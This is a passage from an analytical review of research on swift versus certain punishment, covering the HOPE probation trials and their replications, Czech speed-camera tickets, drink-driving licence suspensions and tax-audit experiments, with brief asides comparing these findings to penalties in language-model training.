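A 65 per cent chance of a sanction is high, but the judge had promised to punish every violation. In 2009 Hawken and Kleiman reported that the programme punished nearly every violation. The later figure of 65 per cent comes from matching each recorded violation to the sanctions in the court file. It is an upper limit, because officers did not record every violation. They estimated that 10 to 20 per cent went unreported, which would lower the real chance of a sanction to between 52 and 59 per cent. Several officers admitted that they dealt with late or missed appointments themselves unless they saw a pattern.

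The probationers seem not to have noticed that some violations went unpunished. When Hawken and colleagues asked them how likely a violation was to bring punishment, they put the chance close to 100 per cent. Their officers put it at about 90 per cent, which was also too high.

This finding rests on a survey of 38 probationers, out of 387 whom the researchers might have reached. People who are easy to find after several years may also be more likely to follow rules. The survey also doesn't show where the belief came from. It could have come from quick punishment, as the signal theory predicts, but the judge had also told every probationer directly that a violation meant jail. Without a matching survey of the control group, we can't tell how much HOPE raised the perceived risk.

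That reputation may not survive lax enforcement. Alm left the bench in 2016 and later became Honolulu's prosecutor. He told the Honolulu Star-Advertiser that the courts had stopped imposing immediate sanctions and that violations were piling up again, including 19 by one woman before anyone moved to revoke her probation. The state judiciary strongly disagreed. It said it still believed in swift consequences but wanted officers and judges to choose them case by case, since research did not support jail for every violation. Hill (2026) reports in *Can Hawaiʻi Kick Meth With Gift Cards And 2-Day Jail Stays?* that the state is looking at both immediate rewards and immediate penalties to deal with methamphetamine.

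### How much of the effect was speed?

The trial is good evidence that HOPE as a whole worked better than ordinary probation in Honolulu for a year, but it provides almost no evidence about the effect of swift punishment by itself. Bulman, in *Hawaii HOPE*, describes the old consequences as "typically delayed and uncertain", and no group in the trial faced only one of those problems. Hawken and Kleiman say they could not tell whether random testing alone would have produced the result.

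Greater certainty of punishment could explain some of HOPE's effect, as a rough calculation suggests. Suppose a drug can be detected for two working days after use, and a month has 22 working days. With HOPE's six random tests a month, the chance of at least one test in those two days is 1 − (16/22)², or about 47 per cent. If a failed test brings a sanction 65 per cent of the time, each use of the drug carries a 31 per cent risk of punishment. A control who ignored the date of the monthly test would have a 9 per cent chance of failing it and then about an 8 per cent chance of a sanction, for an overall risk of 0.7 per cent. On these assumptions, HOPE made punishment more than 40 times as likely. For a control who stayed clean just before each test, the risk was close to zero.

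If HOPE also replaced a year's wait with immediate punishment, someone who discounts like the average former prisoner in Italy would give the threat only about a third more weight, far less than the effect of a fortyfold rise in certainty. But for someone who discounts by 1 per cent a day, the threat would weigh 39 times as much, so speed could matter about as much as certainty. Methamphetamine accounted for 62 per cent of the positive tests in the early HOPE study, and its users may well be more impatient than the average prisoner. The trial did not measure their impatience.

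Frequent testing also makes punishment faster, so the effects of frequency and speed are hard to separate here, even in principle. A person who uses drugs every day will wait about four working days on average for the next test if there are six random tests a month, but could wait a whole month for a scheduled test. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the shorter delay.

Many probationers improved without being punished. In the early study, 60 per cent of those in HOPE had no positive drug test in the year after the warning hearing. A failed test never sent them to jail, so association cannot explain their behaviour, at least if it requires actually going there. They were responding to a threat, which may have been more convincing because it was immediate, because they believed it was certain, or because a judge delivered it in person. If a language model is trained without a warning,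 much of HOPE's effect may have no counterpart in its training.

The early years provided a rough test of whether longer jail stays worked better. One judge gave an average of six weeks in jail for a first violation, while the others averaged one week. Hawken and Kleiman found no sign that the longer stays led to fewer later violations. The comparison was not randomised, but it persuaded the judges to make their sentences more similar, and Alm later stopped increasing the penalty for most common repeat violations.

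Hearing dates could not serve as a similar test of speed, because probationers waited for their hearings in custody. A person whose hearing came on the fifth day had been jailed just as promptly as one whose hearing came on the second. HOPE later moved many routine hearings to the end of the jail stay, which delayed the hearing but not the punishment.

Hawken and colleagues concluded that little was known about how much swiftness and certainty each contributed. They suggested testing whether serving arrest warrants within two days works better than serving them within four, and whether the improvement is worth the cost. Such a trial would have to give both groups the same warning, the same drug tests and the same chance of going to jail.

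## The replications of HOPE and the dispute over them

The Honolulu results came from a single court, under the judge who had invented the programme. To find out whether HOPE would work elsewhere, the US Justice Department paid four counties (Saline in Arkansas, Essex in Massachusetts, Clackamas in Oregon and Tarrant in Texas) to copy it and an independent team to test the copies. Lattimore, Dawes and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of the Honest Opportunity Probation with Enforcement Demonstration Field Experiment*, reported that HOPE did not reduce reoffending there. Researchers have argued ever since about why, and the answer affects how much credit swift punishment deserves.

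### Four counties, 1,504 people

Between August 2012 and September 2014, the evaluators randomly assigned 743 people to HOPE and 761 to probation as usual. The participants were 31 years old on average and had an average of seven previous arrests, compared with about 17 in the Honolulu trial. The HOPE groups got the Hawaiian procedure, with a warning hearing, random drug tests and a few days in jail for each violation.

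| Outcome | HOPE | Probation as usual |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 40% | 44% |
| Probation revoked | 25% | 22% |
| New conviction | 28% | 26% |
| Missed a visit to the probation officer | 30% | 44% |
| Positive drug swab at the 6-month interview | 15.5% | 29.9% |
| Positive drug swab at the 12-month interview | 12.5% | 31.2% |
| Went to jail at least once | 82% | 56% |
| Average days in jail | 47 | 33 |
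| Average cost per person over 24 months | $14,735 | $11,413 |

None of the first three differences is statistically significant. For arrests, a rough 95 per cent confidence interval runs from nine percentage points fewer under HOPE to one point more. The trial is consistent with a modest benefit, but not with one close to the 26-point drop in Honolulu's first year. The result resembles Honolulu's later follow-up, when the two groups differed by only five points on new charges.

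HOPE made revocation more common in Arkansas and Oregon. Judges there seldom revoked ordinary probation, so HOPE had little room to lower the rate. It also gave people many more chances to fail. Across the four sites, the HOPE groups took 26,991 drug tests and the control groups took 4,942. In Texas, HOPE probationers kept their probation longer than the control group did, but about as many eventually lost it.

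The favourable results in the table are weaker than they look. Nearly all of the improvement in missed visits came from Oregon, where 20 per cent of the HOPE group missed one, compared with 68 per cent of the controls. At the other sites the two groups were about equal. The swab results come from only 187 people at six months and 149 at twelve. The interviewers didn't test anyone in custody, and HOPE probationers went to jail more often, so the heaviest drug users in the HOPE group may not have been tested. Still, the gap at twelve months is large, with 9 positives out of 72 in the HOPE group and 24 out of 77 among the controls, and it fits the steep fall in positive results over each HOPE probationer's first few tests.

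In Honolulu, HOPE had roughly halved the days of incarceration that judges imposed. In the replication, it increased days in jail without an offsetting reduction in prison time.

### How fast the sanctions came

The evaluators used eleven measures to check whether the sites were really running HOPE. The hardest to meet was holding a hearing within three days of the violation, which only Texas did at least 60 per cent of the time.

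| | Arkansas | Massachusetts | Oregon | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing within three days of the violation | 38% | 56% | 37% | 66% |
| Hearing within a week | 67% | 71% | 58% | 82% |
| Sanction began within three days of the hearing | 76% | 60% | 63% | 83% |
| Violations that led to a sanction | 97% | 91% | 96% | over 99% |

According to the evaluation's summary, more than three-quarters of violators had a hearing within a week. Weighting the site figures by the number of violations gives about 70 per cent within a week and about 50 per cent within three days. The replications therefore took a week to reach the share that Honolulu had reached in 72 hours.

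Among the Oregon violations that missed the three-day target, the average wait was 27 days and the longest was 306. Many of these cases involved people who had run away. The Oregon site, Clackamas County, covers 1,883 square miles, much of it forest, and Portland is just over the county line.

Even a hearing that met the target could come long after the offence, because the time was counted from the violation the officers recorded. Lattimore and colleagues imagine someone who takes drugs at a party on Friday afternoon, gives a urine sample on Monday, has a hearing on Wednesday or Thursday, and goes to jail, perhaps on Friday. By then a week has passed since the party, even though the court acted promptly. They conclude that nobody knows how swift a sanction has to be, and they agree with Philip Cook, who argued in 2016 that a punishment within days can't compete with the immediacy of a high.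 Cook expected a delay of days to work better than one of months, but not dramatically better.

The theories of delay give little reason to think the three-day line matters. Someone who discounts by 1 per cent a day gives a penalty 97 per cent of its weight after three days and 93 per cent after seven. If people instead learned as rats do, and a penalty lost its effect if delayed by more than seconds, both penalties would come far too late. A hearing after four days rather than three could matter more as a signal of how seriously the court takes violations, but only if probationers noticed the difference.

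### Did the jail stays prevent later violations?

The evaluation also followed people from one violation to the next and found that longer jail stays were associated with longer gaps before the next violation. It presents this as relevant to the idea that swift and certain sanctions deter, but its models measure severity, as the length of the jail stay, and leave out the delay before it.

The finding is doubtful even as evidence on severity, because days spent in jail counted toward the time until the next violation. According to the model's coefficients, someone in Arkansas who got no jail for a first violation would typically go about 35 days before the second, while someone who got ten days in jail would go about 43. The gap grows by eight days, but the person spent ten of those 43 days locked up, with little opportunity to miss an appointment or fail a random test. The same calculation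 gives about seven extra days before the third violation and 17 before the fifth, so there may be some deterrence in the later gaps, but much of the pattern could come from the time people spent in jail. A penalty in the training of a language model has no such effect, since subtracting a number from a score doesn't stop the model from answering the next question.

The drug test results suggest the opposite. Among 468 HOPE probationers who had failed a test, each extra day in jail was associated with about 8 per cent higher odds of failing the next one in Arkansas, and with almost no change at the other three sites. Judges probably gave longer stays to people with worse problems, who would have been more likely to fail again anyway, so the Arkansas result needn't mean that jail encourages drug use.

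The sites recorded the dates of violations and hearings, so someone could in principle compare violations that met a quick response with those that met a slow one. That comparison could mislead, because a person who waits 306 days for a hearing has usually been hiding from the police, and might well violate more often afterwards even if the delay itself has no effect.

### Delaware, Washington and the average programme

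Delaware's Decide Your Time programme used the same ideas but relied less on a judge. Probation officers explained the rules and ran a colour-coded system of random weekly urine tests. Anyone who failed a test or missed an appointment spent four days in a violation centre, then had to take two tests a week and attend treatment sessions on Saturday mornings. A second failure added a 6 p.m. curfew, and a third brought five more days in the centre. The case went before a judge only after a fourth. People who stayed clean for three months moved to monthly reporting.

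Daniel O'Connell, John Brent and Christy Visher randomly assigned 400 chronic drug users to Decide Your Time or standard probation, with 200 in each group. After 18 months they found no significant difference in completed probation, arrests or drug use, according to CrimeSolutions, the Justice Department's catalogue of programme evaluations. They measured drug use by failed tests, which may make a programme that tests people so often look worse than it is. Arrests don't have that problem, but with groups of this size, the arrest rates would have had to differ by up to ten percentage points to reach significance. CrimeSolutions also notes that Decide Your Time was not meant as a replication of HOPE, so its failure is stronger evidence against the general idea of swift and certain sanctions than against Alm's version.

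Washington State had better results. It introduced a policy called Swift and Certain throughout its community supervision system, and Hamilton and colleagues found that people then spent less time in prison because the state revoked supervision less often. Nagin (2016), in *Project HOPE*, points out that this study was a quasi-experiment, without random assignment. It compared people before and after the change, and Washington legalised marijuana during the same period, which could itself have affected the results.

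Washington also had to change its sanctions partway through to discourage absconding. Kleiman (2016), in *Swift–Certain–Fair*, dates the improvement from that change. The threat of immediate jail gives people who expect to fail a test a good reason not to turn up, and once they have absconded, their punishment is neither swift nor certain.

Pattavina, Long and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the effectiveness of HOPE/swift-certain-fair supervision programs*, combined 18 studies covering 24 evaluations. On average, the programmes reduced reoffending by a statistically significant but very small amount, with an effect size of −0.058. If that is a correlation, the usual measure in this kind of review, it is equivalent to 47 per cent of people reoffending with the programme and 53 per cent without it. If it is a standardised difference, the gap is about half as big. Both readings are compatible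 with the four-point difference in arrests at the four sites.

Pattavina and colleagues also looked for features of the programmes or studies that were associated with better results, and found little or nothing. This comparison depends on the programmes differing, but nearly all of them promised quick, certain and mild sanctions together. The average result, like that of the Honolulu trial, therefore measures the effect of the whole package.

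### Do the results refute swiftness?

A sceptic could argue from the four-site trial that swiftness does not deter people, or not enough to matter. On this argument, the HOPE sites punished violations swiftly and ordinary probation in the same counties did not. If swiftness deterred people, the HOPE groups would have had clearly fewer arrests, but they didn't.

Even in Texas, which came close to Honolulu's speed, the HOPE group was not significantly slower to reoffend than the control group. This weakens a possible defence of HOPE, that the sites were too slow because half of the hearings missed the three-day target. The Texas court also had experience from already running a similar programme called SWIFT. Texas, the fastest of the four sites, was the only one where HOPE significantly postponed revocation, but four sites are far too few to show that speed was the reason.

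Other probation offices would probably also struggle to run HOPE better than these sites did. Each site had a federal grant and a full-time coordinator. Hawken, who had evaluated the Honolulu programme, led a team that visited regularly to correct mistakes, sometimes with Alm. If HOPE fails whenever hearings take a week, the theory of swift punishment might still be right, but most probation offices could not use it.

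Oregon is a clear exception to the claim that ordinary probation was slow. Its probation officers could jail some violators on their own authority, while HOPE cases had to wait for a judge. Lattimore, Dawes and colleagues (2017) note that violators in the control group could therefore be sanctioned sooner than those in HOPE. Their volume of site reports, which has the same title as the main evaluation, also says local officials told them that HOPE was a new label for things they already did.

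The records fit that account. In Oregon's control group, the next recorded event after a violation was jail 481 times and another violation 356 times. In the other three sites' control groups combined, it was jail 256 times and another violation 1,185 times. Oregon was therefore a poor test of swiftness, and its control group may even have been punished more swiftly than its HOPE group. But in Arkansas, Massachusetts and Texas, most violations under ordinary probation did not lead to jail, and HOPE did not clearly reduce arrests there either. The eleven measures covered only the HOPE groups, so the difference in delay between HOPE and ordinary probation is unknown at every site.

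The two groups may have differed less in what they expected than in how they were treated. In interviews, both strongly expected their officer to discover a violation and have them arrested, though after a year HOPE probationers were more certain that the judge would act. If the controls already expected to be arrested, HOPE could add only so much to the threat, however quickly it responded to violations.

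The remaining assumption is that a benefit from swiftness would show up in arrests. HOPE mostly punished drug use, missed tests and missed appointments. A quick penalty for a failed drug test might reduce drug use, as the swabs suggest it did, without stopping burglary by people who steal for other reasons. HOPE may also have done harm that cancelled out some of its benefit, which could leave the arrest rate almost unchanged even if the penalties deterred some crime. Probationers spent more days in jail, and some lost their jobs because they had to leave work for drug tests.

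This objection is reasonable, but supporters of HOPE are in a weak position to make it. Fewer arrests were among the main reasons for copying the Honolulu programme, so a failure to reduce arrests elsewhere should count against HOPE.

If the replications show that swiftness doesn't deter, as the sceptic argues, then by the same reasoning they show that certainty doesn't either, and far more evidence supports certainty. The replications punished between 91 and more than 99 per cent of violations, whereas in Honolulu the figure was at most 65 per cent. The two figures come from different kinds of records, but punishment in the replications was probably more certain than in the original, as well as slower. A better conclusion is that small sanctions, even when quick and nearly certain, were not enough to cut arrests much among these people. The trial can't show whether the same sanctions would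 have worked any worse if they had come a month later.

Some probationers gave a simpler explanation. Most of those interviewed at length said they had not thought much about punishment before breaking a rule, although they knew what would happen. A quicker penalty wouldn't deter people who never considered it. A few planned to go back to their old lives as soon as probation ended. Others came to understand the message over time.

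### Alm, Kleiman and their critics

Alm did not accept that the trial had tested his programme. Alm (2016), in *HOPE Probation*, argues that the evaluators in both the four-site and the Delaware trials mistook HOPE for a programme of sanctions alone. In his account, the judge and the probation officer build a working relationship with each probationer, and the officer uses established rehabilitation methods. The jail stays, he says, make people more willing to change, and the officer and treatment providers help them do it. He also objects to equating HOPE with swift-certain-fair programmes. None of the eleven measures covered the supportive work, so a site could score well on them without, in Alm's view, running HOPE.

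The evaluators replied that they had tested the programme the Justice Department advertised. Its call for applications listed the warning, the testing and the sanctions, but not the rehabilitation methods that Alm now considered essential. At least two of the sites already used such methods in ordinary probation, so HOPE there may have come close to the combination he had in mind. But nobody measured how much rehabilitation either group received, and staff at one site said that HOPE's demands left them less time for it.

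Alm could be right about HOPE, but his defence weakens the case for speed. If quick and certain jail stays do little without a supportive officer, the officer may have been responsible for much of Honolulu's success, or the two may work only in combination. We can't tell which from the Honolulu trial, because the HOPE group got both Alm and the swift sanctions.

Kleiman, who had evaluated the Honolulu programme with Hawken, was more willing to accept the unfavourable findings. He called Delaware largely a failure and the four-site results mixed, but he also listed successes, including a South Dakota programme for people whose offences involved alcohol, a pilot with parolees in Seattle, and SWIFT in Tarrant County, Texas. Tarrant County was also one of the four replication sites, and SWIFT became identical to HOPE once the trial began. An earlier report had found that SWIFT worked, but the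 randomised trial of nearly the same programme in the same county found no significant effect on arrests. The earlier result may have been real, but the discrepancy is a reason to be careful with the rest of the list.

Before the replication's results came out, Duriez, Cullen and Manchak (2014) had warned in *Is Project HOPE Creating a False Sense of Hope?* that states were adopting HOPE on limited evidence. In *It's Hopeless*, Cullen, Pratt and Turanovic (2016) faulted their fellow criminologists for welcoming HOPE when they would have condemned a boot camp. They argued that criminologists favored HOPE because a caring judge had invented it, respected scholars had evaluated it, and it promised less severity. They consider it zero-tolerance supervision under a pleasant name, and wrote that even if HOPE worked, they would not want probation to become another form of policing.

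That last objection is about values, so arrest figures can't settle it. Their complaint about evidence is stronger. Cullen, Pratt and colleagues (2018), in *When bad news arrives*, describe how prominent advocates kept expressing confidence in HOPE after the four-site trial, by which time it had reportedly spread to 160 locations in 31 states. They worry that no result could now dislodge HOPE. Alm's explanation is easier to refute, since it predicts that sanctions combined with good rehabilitation will beat rehabilitation alone. But he offered it after seeing the results, so it needs its own trial.

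Official opinion has become more cautious but has not turned against HOPE. The National Institute of Justice's *Rigorous Multi-Site Evaluation Finds HOPE Probation Model Offers No Advantage* (2018) repeats the evaluators' warning that HOPE could still work in some places, because much depends on what ordinary probation is like. In Honolulu, people who kept violating probation risked many years in prison, while in at least two of the replication sites revocation could bring no more than about 90 days. A few days in jail may deter people more when a decade in prison could follow, in which case part of the effect in Honolulu was due to severity.

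Three years later, the Niskanen Center's *The Need for Increased Funding for HOPE/SCF* (2021) called for bigger and longer-lasting programmes and better research, on the grounds that these programmes had improved compliance. Pattavina and colleagues, including Cullen, concluded that the evidence was too weak to justify further government funding for the programmes as a way of reducing reoffending. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because attending appointments and not reoffending are different outcomes. At the four sites, HOPE did somewhat better than ordinary probation on attendance, mostly in Oregon, where its sanctions may have been slower.

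## Studies that vary the delay and little else

The HOPE trials can't isolate the effect of swift punishment, because HOPE changed so much else. A town near Prague that fell badly behind with its speeding tickets provides a much cleaner test. Drivers there slowed down just as much after a ticket that came three months late as after one that came within weeks.

Other researchers have compared licence suspensions, tax audits and court cases that moved at different speeds. Their results conflict, partly because most of these studies varied more than the delay.

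### The speed cameras of Říčany

In 2014 the town of Říčany installed cameras on five commuter roads. The cameras measure each car's average speed over several hundred metres and record every car, speeding or not. Dušek and Traxler could therefore use data on 26 million rides to follow the same cars before and after a ticket.

The town sends a ticket to the car's owner if the car was at least 14 km/h over the limit. Dušek and Traxler focused on each car's first ticket for a minor offence, which carries a fine of 900 crowns, or about $40, so everyone in the comparison faced the same severity. The owner has 15 days after delivery to pay before a late penalty can raise the total to 5,000 crowns.

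The first delays were accidental. The cameras began recording offences in September 2014, but the town couldn't send tickets from a camera until the national police had approved that camera, and approvals arrived one at a time between mid-October and early December. Two people who sped in the same week could get their tickets weeks apart because they had passed different cameras. In March 2015 a fifth camera started up and recorded far more offences than the others, and the median wait grew from 5 days to 90 before the town hired more staff. Dušek and Traxler used 14,251 tickets from this backlog period.

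A randomized experiment followed, running from October 2015 to January 2017 and covering another 11,232 tickets. The town's software listed each day's offences in random order. One clerk worked through roughly the first third of each list for the most recent days, and those tickets went out within about four days. The other clerks always took the oldest cases, so the remaining tickets typically waited two to four weeks.

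To measure speeding, Dušek and Traxler compared each car's rides in the 32 weeks before the ticket arrived with its rides in the 24 weeks afterwards. They left out the ride that led to the ticket, because otherwise a driver who had been unusually fast that day would seem to improve just by going back to normal.

| Ticket sent | Tickets | Fines paid on time | Fall in share of rides above the limit |
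|---|---|---|---|
| Backlog: within 4 days | 843 | 73.3% | 12.1 points |
| Backlog: 5 days to 4 weeks | 3,829 | 72.2% | 10.8 points |
| Backlog: 4 to 8 weeks | 3,117 | 66.9% | 10.9 points |
| Backlog: 8 to 12 weeks | 2,295 | 65.6% | 11.0 points |
| Backlog: 12 to 16 weeks | 4,167 | 65.4% | 11.3 points |
| Random order: within 4 days | 3,337 | 77.5% | 8.6 points |
| Random order: 5 days to 2 weeks | 4,318 | 76.5% | 8.2 points |
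| Random order: 2 to 4 weeks | 3,244 | 76.6% | 9.2 points |
| Random order: 4 to 6 weeks | 333 | 76.0% | 8.3 points |

These figures add the estimated effect of each delay to the result for the baseline group (5 days to 4 weeks in the backlog, 5 days to 2 weeks in the experiment). Before the ticket, about a quarter of the rides were above the limit. A ticket cut that share by 34 to 44 per cent. The fall began as soon as the ticket arrived and lasted the full 24 weeks.

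The last column hardly changes with the delay. Tickets sent within four days looked somewhat better in the backlog period, but few were sent that fast, and their advantage in average speed weakened when the researchers changed their method. In the experiment, which had four times as many swift tickets, average speed fell slightly less after a swift ticket than after a baseline ticket.

One weakness of the backlog comparison is that it counted a car only if the cameras recorded it again after the ticket. A driver who used the road for a month and never came back would drop out of the sample if the ticket was late but not if it was prompt. About 72 per cent of the cars in the baseline group stayed in the sample, against 57 per cent of those with the latest tickets. Dušek and Traxler re-ran the analysis with rules that kept nearly equal shares of both groups, and the results for late tickets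 were much the same.

Crime scholars expected delay to matter more. In Dušek and Traxler's survey, 48 per cent of them gave swiftness a major role (54 per cent of the economists but only 38 per cent of the criminologists). The scholars were also told that a ticket sent after one or two weeks cut the speeding rate by 10 percentage points, and were asked to predict the effect of faster and slower tickets. On average, they expected a cut of 15.6 points from a ticket sent within four days and 6.6 points from one sent after four to eight weeks. Judging by the backlog data, tickets that late could have done at most about 1.5 points worse than the baseline, less than half the loss the scholars predicted. Only 203 of the 1,906 people sent the survey finished it, so the average scholar may think differently. Dušek presented the findings unchanged in a Hamburg lecture in June 2026.

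### What drivers learned from a late ticket

If an offender has to associate the punishment with the act, as Beccaria believed, a three-month delay should have made the tickets less effective. It didn't, which is good evidence against the association theory for delays of weeks and months. The details printed on the ticket may be enough to tell a driver what the punishment is for.

The evidence is of little use for judging much shorter delays. Even a ticket sent the next day took a few more days to arrive, so no driver in the study received a penalty while still driving. In a 2018 review of research on celerity, Pratt and Turanovic questioned the practical relevance of psychological experiments that measure delay in seconds. Conversely, we can't use a study of tickets to predict the effect of a penalty after ten seconds. Police in Dubai and Abu Dhabi have tried sending text messages within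 minutes of a traffic offence, which would be a closer test, though Dušek and Traxler note the safety problem with texting people who are driving.

Discounting is harder to rule out. In Dušek and Traxler's model, a driver multiplies the expected cost of the next ticket by

β · δ · [q · (1 − δ) + δ]

where δ is the discount factor for one period, q is the driver's estimate of the chance that the ticket will come after one period rather than two, and β is an extra markdown that impatient people apply to anything that isn't immediate. A late ticket can teach the driver to expect the next one late as well, which lowers q. But q matters only through the square brackets. If δ is close to 1, the brackets stay close to 1 whatever the driver believes about delays.

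Suppose a period is 90 days. At the rate Mastrobuoni and Rivers estimated for former prisoners in Italy, δ is about 0.93, so a driver who goes from expecting prompt tickets to expecting late ones gives the next fine 7 per cent less weight. For someone who discounts by 1 per cent a day, δ is 0.40 and the fine gets 60 per cent less weight. If the response to a ticket shrank in the same proportion, the 10.8-point fall in the speeding rate would become about 10.0 points at the Italian rate and 4.4 at 1 per cent a day. The margin of error for the most delayed tickets is a little over one point. The data therefore rule out very steep discounting, if late tickets really changed what drivers expected, but are too imprecise to distinguish the Italian rate from no discounting.

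Under the formula, drivers could also be very impatient without reacting to the delay. A small β reduces the weight of every ticket by the same factor, because even a prompt ticket comes later than the pleasure of driving fast.

Dušek and Traxler think drivers learned mainly from receiving a ticket at all. The cameras have no flash or warning sign, so many drivers may not have known that anyone was enforcing the limit. They would learn this from a ticket whether it arrived early or late.

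Recipients learn much less from the letter about what happens to people who don't pay, and it doesn't explain the late penalty properly. The signal theory could therefore still be right, and the payment figures are consistent with it. Delays of four weeks or more cut timely payment by 5 to 7 percentage points, a relative fall of 7 to 9 per cent, which left the office with another 53 to 68 fines to chase for every 1,000 tickets.

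The results don't fit a rival explanation based on a legal deadline. The town has one year from the offence to collect the fine, so an owner who gets a ticket late has less time to hold out. If that explained the results, payment would have kept falling as the delay grew, but it dropped after about three weeks and then stayed level. The deadline also can't explain why payment was about 4 percentage points higher for tickets sent the day after the offence than for those sent after 5 to 14 days (p = 0.066).

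Resentment explains the results nearly as well as the signal theory. Someone who gets a fine two months after the event may feel less inclined to cooperate, and Dušek and Traxler have no test that separates the two explanations. The effect of delay on payment is also less certain than the result for speeding because it comes entirely from the backlog period. Only 333 tickets in the experiment were more than four weeks late, too few to detect an effect of this size. Most of the backlog effect was late payment rather than lasting refusal. After a year, during which the office pursued people who had missed the deadline, the differences were smaller and no longer statistically significant.

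Slow tickets did have one clear drawback, the time lost before they arrived. When Dušek and Traxler counted from the date of the offence instead of the date of delivery, drivers with prompt tickets slowed down weeks earlier, and by about week 13, when everyone had a ticket, the groups were indistinguishable. Cars in the sample passed a camera at least once a week on average, so a twelve-week delay allowed at least 1.3 extra rides above the limit per car. That isn't many for one car, but the town sent thousands of tickets that late. Dušek and Traxler saw no sign of a ticket's effect wearing off, so the lost time was probably not made up later.

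### Taking a drunk driver's licence at once

By contrast, American drink-driving laws seem to show that speed matters a great deal. Some states suspend a driver's licence only after a court convicts, while others do it straight after the arrest. In those other states, according to Time, the arresting officer takes the licence or the motor vehicle department cancels it by letter. The suspension usually lasts 90 days and is separate from any criminal charge, and the driver can appeal.

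In *Effects of drivers' license suspension policies on alcohol-related crash involvement* (2007), Wagenaar and Maldonado-Molina analysed monthly data on fatal crashes in 46 states from 1976 to 2002. They estimated the effect of each state's laws separately, allowing for other drink-driving measures, and then pooled the estimates. Suspension before conviction reduced involvement in fatal alcohol-related crashes by 5 per cent, which they estimated saved at least 800 lives a year. Suspension after conviction had no discernible effect. They concluded that the speed of a penalty matters more than its severity.

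But the faster penalty was also more certain. If the police arrest 100 drivers and the courts convict 70, a law that suspends licences only after conviction can reach at most 70 of them, while immediate suspension can reach nearly all 100. The other 30 keep their licences under the slower law because the courts did not convict them, and faster trials would not change that.

Ordinary discounting is too weak to explain the result. At the Italian rate, a six-month wait for a trial takes about 14 per cent off a penalty, which hardly seems enough to turn a law that saves 800 lives a year into one that saves none. Either drivers who drink are far more impatient than the average former prisoner, or much of the effect came from the greater certainty of punishment. Association is even less likely to explain most of the effect, because most drivers have never lost a licence for drinking and could only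 have been responding to a threat.

Oddly, the laws had similar effects on crashes involving drivers at every level of alcohol, including those with as little as 0.01 per cent in their blood, whom a drink-driving law would not normally punish. People who know they could lose their licence that night may all drink less, however much they usually drink. But the same pattern would appear if states that passed these laws were also becoming stricter about alcohol in ways the analysis missed.

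Severity may matter too. NHTSA, the American road safety agency, cites a 2017 study by Fell and Scherer in which states with immediate suspension had fewer drinking drivers in fatal crashes, especially where the suspension lasted at least 91 days. The agency warns that much of the research on these laws is dated. An earlier review of 12 evaluations up to 1991 found an average reduction of 13 per cent, though it covered several types of crash.

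### Waiting for the tax inspector

In experiments on tax, having to wait to find out whether a return would be checked made people more honest. Someone who cheats on a tax return knows about the offence during that wait, whereas a speeding driver may not know about theirs until the ticket comes.

Muehlbacher, Mittone and colleagues (2012), in *Uncertainty resolution in tax experiments*, paid 52 students in Trento 20 euros each for doing crosswords, then told them they owed 6 euros in tax. The students put whatever they chose to pay in an envelope marked with a private code. An experimenter rolled a die to decide whether to open it, with a one in six chance. Anyone found to have underpaid would owe the missing tax plus a fine of twice that amount. For 25 of the students, the experimenter rolled the die as soon as they handed in the envelope. The other 27 knew before they paid that they would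 have to come back in three weeks to find out whether their envelope would be opened.

A student who paid nothing kept 6 euros for certain and had a one in six chance of losing 18, so cheating gained 3 euros on average. In the delayed group, 59 per cent of students paid in full, compared with 28 per cent in the immediate group. Among those who cheated, the median payment was 4 euros in the delayed group and nothing in the immediate group. By contrast, Becker's risk-neutral offender would cheat in either group, and discounting would make cheating more attractive to those who had to wait.

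Muehlbacher and colleagues attribute this to dread, since paying the tax is the easiest way to avoid three weeks of worrying about an audit. With so few students, the size of the effect is very uncertain, and a 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from about 6 to 57 percentage points. The students also knew the exact date of the audit, which may have kept it on their minds more than a real tax audit would, since that can come at any time over several years. The researchers did not recommend slow audits in general. They wrote that if a tax office wants its fines to shape what people do next, the fines should come sooner after the return.

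Kogler, Mittone and Kirchler (2016), in *Delayed feedback on tax audits affects compliance and fairness perceptions*, found a similar effect with a delay of less than half an hour. They had 126 students in Vienna file 22 tax returns in a row, with an announced audit chance of about 15 per cent. Some students learned after each return whether they had been audited, while the others got all their results at the end. Students with delayed feedback paid 69 per cent of the tax they owed, compared with 51 per cent for those with immediate feedback.

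Discounting can't matter much over half an hour, and dread probably explains only part of the gap, because the gap grew during the session as compliance fell among the students who got immediate feedback. They saw three audits in 22 rounds, about as many as they had been told to expect, but people tend to underrate a rare event when they learn about it from experience, since most rounds pass without it. Students who had only the announcement to go on rated the chance of detection higher and thought the fines more severe, although the fines were the same.

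Fast feedback therefore weakened the threat by showing these students how often nothing happened. The signal theory, in which a quick penalty may suggest a strong enforcer, works in reverse here, because a cheat who quickly learns that there was no audit knows that the danger has passed. Probation officers in Honolulu had the same problem when they let violations go with a warning.

The gap could have arisen because people often evade more just after an audit, and only the immediate group knew when the audits were. Kogler and colleagues therefore left out the rounds that followed each audit, and a gap of about 16 points remained. The delayed group also rated the tax authority less fair, at 4.7 out of 9 compared with 6.4 in the immediate group. This partly supports the idea that Czech car owners resented late tickets, although in Vienna the group that felt less fairly treated still paid more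 tax.

Buckenmaier and colleagues tested their distinction between the date of the news and the date of the punishment by varying the two separately in a laboratory experiment. Punishing at once and delaying both the news and the punishment as long as possible deterred cheating equally well, for both first and repeat offences. The delays in between deterred cheating less.

None of the four mechanisms would produce that pattern by itself, but discounting and dread together could. If the hyperbolic discounter with k at 0.0117 faces a penalty of 20, and each day of waiting adds 0.044 of dread, the penalty weighs 20 if it comes at once, about 16 after a month and less than 14 after four months. By the end of a year, the accumulated dread brings it back to about 20. These numbers are invented to fit the pattern, and a different balance of impatience and worry would give a different curve. A court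 that halves its delays could therefore weaken deterrence if it moves from the far end of such a curve to the middle.

### Courts in Italy, the Czech Republic and Denmark

Delay matters most in real courts, but it is also hardest to study there because slow cases tend to be complicated, and a defendant who refuses to cooperate may both slow the case and be more likely to reoffend.

Comparing whole regions avoids some of that but can confuse cause and effect. Dušek and Traxler cite Pellegrina (2008), who found more crime in Italian regions with slower courts. Slow courts may encourage crime, but high crime also crowds the courts. Dušek (2015) studied a Czech reform that shortened criminal procedure and found only weak effects, on burglary and embezzlement. Neither result shows which mechanism was at work, since regional crime rates include crimes both by people who have been through the courts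 and by people who have only heard of them.

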